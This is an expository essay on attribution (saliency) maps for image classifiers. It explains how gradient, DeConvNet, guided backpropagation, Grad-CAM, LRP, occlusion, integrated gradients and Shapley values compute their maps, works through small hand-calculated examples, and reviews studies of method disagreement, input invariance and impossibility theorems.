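# Whether attribution maps explain what a neural network computes

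## What an attribution map is and how the main methods compute one

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each part of a neural network's input a score meant to measure how responsible that part is for one chosen output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the parts are pixels and the scores are displayed as a second image that is bright where pixels scored high.

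People use attribution maps because a trained network outputs numbers without reasons. They want to know which features mattered to a prediction and by how much, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Dozens of methods now produce such maps, and the results often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order. Judging any of these maps requires knowing how the method computes it, which takes a little knowledge of the underlying network.

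### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "Afghan hound" or "car wheel". A typical example is the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. Zeiler and Fergus first subtract the average training picture, so a pixel darker than average has a negative value.

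The network is a stack of layers, and each layer calculates new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant (the bias), and passes on the sum. In a convolutional layer, a neuron takes its inputs only from a small patch, and the layer reuses one set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. The first layer of the Zeiler and Fergus network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, each applied at 110 by 110 positions, giving 96 channels and over a million neurons.

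Two more operations, ReLU and max pooling, matter a great deal for attribution. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. Without some nonlinear operation like this, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear formula. Max pooling shrinks a channel by keeping only the largest value in each small window, here 3 by 3 positions.

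At the top, the last layer produces one number for each class, the class score or logit, written S(c) for class c. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

Most attribution methods explain the score for a class rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason while discussing a related technique, which synthesizes an image that a network rates highly for a class. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so a method that targets the probability may end up describing the other classes.

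The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each number the output depends on. Each slope is how fast the output changes when that number alone changes a little. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input, multiplying local slopes layer by layer. Training uses the slopes of the network's error with respect to its weights to adjust those weights. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes of a class score with respect to the pixels.

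### The gradient map

The documentation for TorchRay, Facebook's software library of attribution methods, defines attribution as the problem of finding which part of the input is responsible for the value that a network computes. "Responsible" can be read in several ways. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, while Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find which pattern in the input caused a neuron inside the network to respond.

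Simonyan and colleagues start from a case where the answer is easy. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The gradient map therefore scores pixel i by

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the chosen class score and xᵢ the value of the pixel. For colour images they take the largest of the pixel's three slopes. A high score means that a small change in the pixel would move the class score a lot. This is an exact property of the network, although a local one: a pixel can matter greatly and still have a slope near zero, if the score happens to be flat around the image in question.

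They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and tested this in ILSVRC-2013, a public object-localisation contest. They used a colour-segmentation program to extend the high-scoring area of the gradient map to the rest of the object, then drew a box around the result. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, had learned from marked object locations. This is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, though some of the credit belongs to the segmentation program. The result shows that pixels with large gradients tend to fall on objects, but not whether the network based its decision on the object or the background.

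### Three ways back through a ReLU

At a convolutional layer, the backward pass applies the same filters in reverse. At a max-pooling step, it sends the signal to the position that had the largest value in the forward pass, and every other position in the window gets zero. At a ReLU, the true derivative lets the signal through if the unit was active and stops it otherwise. Apart from the weights, which are the same for every image, the backward pass uses only two records from the forward pass, together called the bottleneck information: which ReLU units were active and which position had the largest value in each pooling window.

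Zeiler and Fergus based DeConvNet on a different idea, running the network in reverse. To examine one neuron, they set all other activations in its layer to zero, then undo each layer in turn until they reach the pixels. At each step they return every pooled value to the position of the maximum, which they had stored in "switches", apply a ReLU, and filter the result with the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues found that DeConvNet matches the gradient calculation at convolutional and pooling layers. The two differ only at the ReLU, where DeConvNet zeroes negative values in the backward signal, whether or not the unit was active in the forward pass.

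Zeiler and Fergus justify the choice by noting that activations in the network are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. In a footnote, they report that they also tried the forward mask and got pictures that were "significantly less clear". They also tested the pictures by covering parts of a few example images with a grey square. The activity of the channel under study dropped sharply when the square hid the region that the DeConvNet picture showed. This result supports the location shown in the picture, but it does not establish whether the fine pattern within that region is specific to the channel.

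Guided backpropagation combines the two conditions, blocking the signal wherever the unit was inactive or the signal is negative. The second condition removes the neurons that would lower the activation under study. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for a network without pooling layers. In such a network, DeConvNet has no switches to use, and it gave no recognizable structure for the higher layers.

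If z is the number that entered the ReLU on the way up and p the signal that arrives from the layer above, the three rules are these:

| Method | Signal handed to the layer below | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | p if z > 0, otherwise 0 | pass the signal where the forward unit was active |
| DeConvNet | p if p > 0, otherwise 0 | pass only positive signal |
| Guided backpropagation | p if z > 0 and p > 0, otherwise 0 | require both |

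Guided backpropagation and DeConvNet differ by only one step in Facebook's code. Guided backpropagation, as implemented in *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop*, sets the signal to zero where the forward input was negative, then sets any remaining negative signal to zero. DeConvNet does only the second step. The resulting pictures nevertheless look very different. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* and judged guided backpropagation the sharpest.

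A sharp attribution map can still misrepresent the network. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither DeConvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Both are modified backpropagation methods, which replace some of the derivative's backward rules with others. A gradient map shows the slope of the score, however one calculates it. For a map from a modified backward pass, one would have to explain separately what the values mean.

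### Multiplying by the input and sharing out the score

Gradient times input keeps the true derivative and multiplies it by the pixel's value:

Mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying a pixel's value by the slope of the network's score with respect to that pixel estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. A pixel whose value is already zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope.

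Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. The method, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, where each channel Aₖ is a small grid of activations. It averages the gradient over the Z positions of each channel to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

M(i, j) = relu( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the Zeiler and Fergus network, the last convolutional grid is 13 by 13, so each cell corresponds to a step of about 17 pixels in the original image. Software must enlarge the map to lay it over the image. For finer detail, *Grad-CAM* combines this map with an existing pixel-level method.

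Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, abandons slopes. It treats the output as a quantity to divide up. Each neuron hands its relevance R down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to the upper neuron j. The division conserves the total at each layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the division becomes unstable, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. According to Sarpong and Commey, this variant reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, so two methods with different motivations can produce the same map.

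Excitation backpropagation divides the signal in the same proportional manner but counts positive weights only:

pᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺ ) pⱼ, with w⁺ = max(w, 0)

It assumes that the activations xᵢ are never negative, which holds after a ReLU. A contrastive variant compares the evidence for one class with the evidence for all the others. It runs the pass a second time with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed, then subtracts the second result from the first at an intermediate layer.

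### Occlusion and the meaning of faithfulness

All the methods so far work from the inside of the network. Occlusion needs only its inputs and outputs. One covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records the difference:

M(patch) = S(image) − S(image with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the picture and measured the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether the network recognizes the object itself or relies on its surroundings. In their examples, the probability fell markedly when the square hid the object. This method requires one run of the network for every position of the square, whereas a gradient map takes a single backward pass.

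A weakness of occlusion is that a uniform grey square adds new edges to the image, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. Grün and colleagues found that the colour of the patch affects the result, so their software also allows filling it with random pixel values. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a perturbation, and a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a black or grey image, a baseline. The choice of either can affect the attribution map.

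A map is faithful to the degree that what it implies about the model matches how the model behaves. Sarpong and Commey stress that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, and that it differs from plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what a person would have pointed to. For example, a map that neatly outlines the dog in a photo is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the leash.

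### Three pixels and two outputs

A network small enough to calculate by hand brings out how much the backward rule decides. It has three pixels with the values x = (1, 1, −1). Each pixel feeds its own ReLU unit, so the activations are h = (1, 1, 0), and the third unit is inactive. Two outputs combine the activations with different weights:

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = 2 − 1 + 0 = 1

y₂ = h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5h₃ = 1 − 3 + 0 = −2

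If these were the scores of two classes, softmax would give them about 95 and 5 per cent.

The backward pass starts from the weights, so the signal that reaches the three ReLU units is (2, −1, 1) for y₁ and (1, −3, 0.5) for y₂. The gradient rule sets the third entry to zero because that unit was inactive. DeConvNet sets the second to zero because it is negative, and guided backpropagation sets both to zero.

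Occlusion here means setting one pixel to zero at a time. Removing pixel 1 changes y₂ from −2 to −3, and removing pixel 2 changes it from −2 to 1, the largest change. Removing pixel 3 has no effect because its unit was already inactive. The values for the other methods come from their formulas. For Grad-CAM, the three units count as one channel because each applies the same one-pixel filter.

| Method | Map for y₁ | Map for y₂ |
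|---|---|---|
| Gradient (with its sign) | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
| LRP | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
| DeConvNet | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Excitation backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (0.67, 0.67, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

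Software usually rescales a map before displaying it. With the peak set to 1, DeConvNet gives (1, 0, 0.5) for both outputs and guided backpropagation gives (1, 0, 0) for both. A viewer could not tell which output either method's map was computed for, even though one output is positive, the other is negative, and they depend on the pixels in different proportions. Both methods assign 0 to pixel 2, the pixel whose deletion changes y₂ most.

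One can fairly defend guided backpropagation's omission of pixel 2 as a design choice, because the method is meant to show what raises an output and pixel 2 lowers both outputs. A reader who knows this will not mistake a dark pixel for an irrelevant one. This defense is weaker for DeConvNet, which marks pixel 3 even though deleting that pixel changes neither output. The defense also doesn't help a reader who wants to know why y₂ is −2, because pixel 2 accounts for almost all of that value.

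The Grad-CAM map is blank for another reason. The signal (1, −3, 0.5) averages to −0.5, so the only channel gets a negative weight and the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero. A completely blank map is less likely in a real network, which has hundreds of channels, but the averaging still discards information. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that omits the averaging for this reason.

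The first four rows agree partly because the example has active pixels of value 1 and a single bend at zero, so the slope at the image predicts the effect of deletion exactly. In a deep network it generally does not. The results also depend on the weights. If the last weight of y₂ were 2 instead of 0.5, DeConvNet would give (0.5, 0, 1) after rescaling and would separate the two outputs, while guided backpropagation would still give (1, 0, 0) for both. The example proves that a modified backward pass can produce the same map for two different outputs, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained networks.

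## The argument that a procedure is not a definition of importance

In the three-pixel example, eight methods produced four different maps for the output y₁, even after rescaling. None contains an arithmetic error, so rechecking the calculations would not help anyone choose between the maps. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) trace the problem to a missing definition. They write that most methods produce intuitive pictures that are "primarily heuristic", which leaves their meaning unclear. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) write more specifically that most methods "do not start from a definition of what makes an input region important". Researchers draw the maps first and look for ways to validate them afterwards.

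Neither paper sets the argument out formally, but one can reconstruct it with three premises:

1. Most attribution methods specify steps of computation and never state what makes a part of the input important to the network.
2. Different steps give different maps for the same network and the same input.
3. Checking afterwards that a map looks right, or that it covers the object, does not supply the missing statement.

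It follows that a map on its own supports no definite claim about the network.

This objection is stronger than the complaint that maps are sometimes wrong, because a map can be wrong only if it implies something. An occlusion score of 3 means that the class score fell by 3 when the grey square covered the patch, which anyone can check by running the network again. The 1 that DeConvNet gave to pixel 3 in the example has no such meaning. Deleting that pixel changes nothing, but this doesn't make the 1 an error, because DeConvNet's rules don't relate the number to deletion.

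### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measures how often explanation methods conflict and whether this bothers the people who use them. It begins with interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw scores differed, because each method has its own scale. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

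From these answers Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their k highest-scoring ones:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both.

They then compared six methods. Four use derivatives: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients (explained below) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. The other two only run the model on altered inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, also explained below. The data were records of criminal defendants, records of loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

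For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, which have just seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple inputs. On those inputs, features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give, but LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90.

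The last two numbers are not directly comparable. The derivative methods ranked every pixel, while LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a few large image segments. Small differences between neighbouring pixels can scramble a pixel ranking. LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this if the first pair measures slopes and the second measures slopes multiplied by the size of the input. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, not because they measure nothing in particular. The disagreement supports the premise that different steps give different maps, but it doesn't show that every method lacks a definition.

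Agreement between methods would not show that importance has been defined, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to these findings by letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may be convenient, but if developers can train a model until two methods agree about it, the methods' agreement is no sign that they measure what the user wants to know.

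### Two networks that differ only in how they encode black

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) kept the attribution method fixed and changed the network in a way that should have made no difference. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black pixels encoded as 0 and white as 1. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. They then built a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white 0.

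The second network needed no training. If m is the shift, w the weights of a first-layer neuron and b₁ its bias, the new bias is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The neuron then computes w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁, as before. All later activations, predictions and gradients are the same in both networks. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same map, a requirement they call input invariance.

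The gradient and guided backpropagation met the requirement that attributions stay the same when the input is shifted by a constant and the network's bias cancels the shift. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the first network computes 2x₁ + x₂ and the image has one white and one black pixel, x = (1, 0). The score is 2, and gradient times input gives (2, 0), which assigns the whole score to the white pixel. Subtracting 1 from each pixel changes the image to (0, −1), and the second network computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3, which is also 2. Gradient times input now gives (0, −1), which assigns nothing to the white pixel that produced the whole score and a negative value to the black one.

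Kindermans and colleagues also showed that one can choose the shift to make the map show almost any picture. They drew a cat and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input match the drawing for one particular digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients (with either a zero or a black baseline) all showed the cat. In this test only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the statistics of the data, was unaffected.

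One can defend integrated gradients here. Zero stands for black in the first network and white in the second, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other, and the results may well differ. Shifting the baseline along with the images makes integrated gradients give identical maps for every constant shift, including the cat, because the difference between image and baseline stays the same, as do the gradients between them. The failure comes from letting an encoding convention determine the baseline. This defense does not help gradient times input, which has no baseline setting to correct.

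Passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favor. Guided backpropagation passed, even though it gave the same map for two different outputs in the three-pixel example.

### Why a convincing picture does not settle the matter

When two maps conflict, people tend to prefer the one that makes sense to them. Krishna and colleagues ran a second study in which 25 participants, about half of them academics, saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Another third concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7 per cent.

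Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would measure faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86 per cent of practitioners use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do comes from these 14 people, so it should be treated with caution. Their reasons are more informative than the percentage. An intuition about which facts ought to predict reoffending is a belief about defendants and gives no information about which facts the model used. A person who suspects that the model has picked up something odd is looking for exactly the cases where the model departs from that intuition.

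Comparing a map with the outline of the object has the same weakness. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their own method also marked pixels on the leaf underneath. A score based on a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as mistakes, but the network may well have used the leaf. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not find an empirical test that distinguishes a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model.

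Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give another reason why maps so often look right. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasize edges, and people tend to look at edges too, so a map can match what a person would have looked at even if it has nothing to do with the model's decision. They also cite two experiments on whether maps help people predict what a network will do. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that maps did not help people predict the answers of a network that answers questions about images, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps helped only a little. These results are stronger evidence against the maps' usefulness than against their faithfulness, because people might also fail to use an accurate map.

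A better way to check a map afterwards is to alter the regions it marks and see whether the output changes. Fong and colleagues list this as one of the two usual kinds of validation, alongside comparison with the image content. It tests a definite claim, but that claim comes from the test, not from the method that produced the map. Someone who validates a guided backpropagation map by blurring its bright regions has in effect defined a region as important if blurring it changes the output, and is using guided backpropagation to guess quickly which regions those are. The guess can be useful as long as someone has checked the method on similar networks and images. Fong and colleagues prefer to compute the map from the effect of the change itself.

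### The gradient has a definition, but of something else

One could reply that this argument does not apply to the plain gradient, because the slope of the score is an exact definition. Fong and Vedaldi accept this, and exempt the gradient when they describe other backpropagation methods as heuristic. They object instead that the gradient does not measure what people usually want from an attribution map.

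They make the point with a linear classifier,

f(x) = w·x + b

whose gradient is w for every image. Suppose there are two pixels and f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2. For the image (0, 1) the score is −1, and for the image (1, 0) it is 1. The gradient map is (3, 1) both times. In the first image it gives the highest importance to a pixel whose value is zero and which therefore added nothing to the score. The map describes the classifier and contains no information about the image.

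Simonyan and colleagues had used the same linear case to argue for the gradient map. Both readings are correct, but for different questions. In both images, changing pixel 1 by a fixed small amount would move the score more than changing pixel 2 by the same amount. The products wᵢxᵢ are a more natural measure of how much each pixel contributed to a particular image's score, and they are (0, 1) for the first image and (3, 0) for the second.

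A deep network is not linear, so its gradient varies from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi think this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and they suggest that the problem explains why gradient maps are often diffuse, with high scores where the image shows nothing relevant. A network built from ReLU units and max pooling consists of many linear pieces. If two images activate the same units and max pooling selects the same positions in both, they lie on the same piece and have identical gradient maps.

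Multiplying by the input solves this problem but brings back the one Kindermans and colleagues exposed. The product wᵢxᵢ measures a pixel's contribution relative to a value of zero, and whether zero means black, white or average grey depends on the encoding. A pixel's contribution is therefore defined only relative to a chosen reference value.

### Axioms in place of a definition

A more ambitious reply is to list the properties that any reasonable measure of importance must have, and then find the measure that has them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this because they distrusted the empirical tests. Three of their requirements, or axioms, matter most here. In them, F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

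- **Sensitivity.** If x and x′ differ in a single feature and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that feature must receive a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same attributions, however differently they are built.
- **Completeness.** The scores must add up to the change in the output: Σᵢ Mᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

The gradient violates sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. The output changes by 1 between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so x gets zero attribution.

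LRP violates implementation invariance. Consider the following two networks, for inputs that are never negative:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

g(x₁, x₂) = relu( relu(x₁ − 1) − x₂ )

The networks f and g have the same output everywhere, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. In f, the two pixels contribute 3 and −1 to a single sum, so LRP divides the output into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner unit has the value 2 and contributes 2 to the outer sum, while x₂ contributes −1, so LRP assigns the pixels 2 and −1. The map therefore depends on the network's wiring as well as the function it computes.

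An attribution method that responds to a network's wiring may be useful for studying its internal mechanism. That sensitivity is clearly a fault when the aim is to find which inputs drive the output, because training can settle by chance on either of two wirings that compute the same function.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to satisfy all three axioms:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

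Integrated gradients starts at the baseline, usually a black image, and fades in the real image in small equal steps, computing the ordinary gradient at each one. A pixel's score is its average gradient along the way multiplied by the total change in its value. In practice, 20 to 300 steps come within 5 per cent of the exact integral, and adding up the scores provides a check on the result. For the function that goes flat at 1, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, as completeness requires. On the networks f and g above, a baseline of zero gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

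The formula follows a straight path from baseline to input, but other paths are possible and give other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. By that theorem, only methods that integrate along a path satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. The first is that a feature with no effect on the function gets zero. The second, linearity, is that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

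### The same axioms, different answers

These axioms still leave much undetermined, even for a function of two variables. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) and let the input be (1, 3), so the output is 1.

With the baseline (0, 0), the straight path consists of the points (α, 3α). x₁ is always the smaller value along this path, so the output has a non-zero slope only in x₁, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). With the baseline (1, 0), the path is (1, 3α). x₁ stays fixed, and the output rises with x₂ until x₂ reaches 1 and is flat from then on, so the result is (0, 1). Changing the baseline moves all of the credit from x₁ to x₂, even though the function, the input and the output are the same.

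Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, but both of these baselines score exactly zero. They also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, which favours (0, 0) if an input of zero means that nothing is there. For images they suggest black, but admit that an image of pure noise would also qualify.

Shapley values divide the credit in another way, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. One adds the features one at a time in some order, replacing the baseline value with the real one, and records how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

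Mᵢ = average over orders of [ v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. For the minimum with baseline (0, 0), adding the first variable leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each variable comes second in half the orders.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
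|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

For the first baseline, one could give x₁ all the credit because it limits the output, or give the two variables equal credit because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Shapley values add an explicit treatment of features that work together. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, since n features have n! orders and even a small image has thousands of pixels, so software estimates them from samples. They also require deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several versions of v. One replaces absent features with values drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the values of the present features. Another averages the output over cases in the data that have the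 same values for the present features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent.

Different ways of filling in absent features can produce very different attributions. Suppose a model returns x₁, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, both average 0, and the input is (1, 1). Replacing absent features independently gives attributions of (1, 0). Averaging over matching cases gives (½, ½), because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁. The second method gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. That result might interest someone who wants to know which features are informative about the prediction, but it would mislead someone checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature.

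### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Defenders of the axioms can accept all this and say that the scores at least have a fixed meaning once the baseline is stated. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets one interpret each score as a contribution to part of the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the stronger claim that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

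Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined what a user can infer from that meaning. Users generally want to know how the model would behave if the input were different, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances or whether an X-ray classifier responds to the hospital's watermark. The paper cites a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome.

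Three functions of one variable are enough to see the difficulty. Take the baseline 0 and the input 2.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − relu(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·relu(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, so every complete method gives a score of 1 in all three cases. But if the user raises x a little, the output goes up in the first case, stays the same in the second and goes down in the third. The user can't tell from the score which of these will happen.

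The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear in a fairly weak sense: if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the score of a feature must depend on its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values applied to models, satisfy both conditions. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline does not lie entirely within the range that the user is asking about.
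- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Now let a user choose between two hypotheses about the model near x, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", using only the attributions. Let r₀ be the probability of a correct answer in the worst case when the first hypothesis is true, and r₁ the same when the second is true. Then

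r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½, so no rule for reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof generalizes the table by starting with a model that has the desired behaviour near x and changing it far from x, where the baseline is, until the score has any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour near x can therefore receive the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that a summary's failure to distinguish the models in their proof matters, even though any summary leaves things out, because those models differ in precisely the respect the user is asking about. They also prove that the gradient, despite its faults, can always show whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods cannot guarantee this, because they still depend on how the model behaves at a distant baseline.

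A more serious objection is that the guarantee concerns the worst case, and the theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data may avoid it. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers. The first is a calculation for very simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and the input at x = 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

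The second answer is an experiment. Researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually responsive to the feature. They checked these predictions by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were near random on images.

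The results on tabular data are more persuasive than those on images. In the image experiment, each feature was a single pixel, and slightly changing one pixel rarely affects a classifier's output. People who look at an attribution map usually care about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment does not show how well a map predicts the effect of changing a whole region.

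### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that one cannot understand a model's behaviour. They recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, for instance, one can draw n random values of the feature within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes noticeably. A model that ignores the feature will never raise a false alarm. If the output can change by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and L is a limit on how steep the model can be, the probability of detecting the dependence is at least

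1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For one feature, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features varied together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. This method of repeated runs also needs a bound on the steepness of the model, which for a deep network may be hard to obtain or too loose to be useful. Integrated gradients takes far less computation, scoring every pixel of an image with at most a few hundred gradient computations, but its scores come with no such guarantee.

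### How much of the argument survives

Sarpong and Commey's survey shows how far the axiomatic view has spread. They mainly argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they locate in five choices: what the absence of a feature means, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which perturbations count as local, and which quantity a backward pass conserves. When two methods disagree, they consider it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these choices along with their maps.

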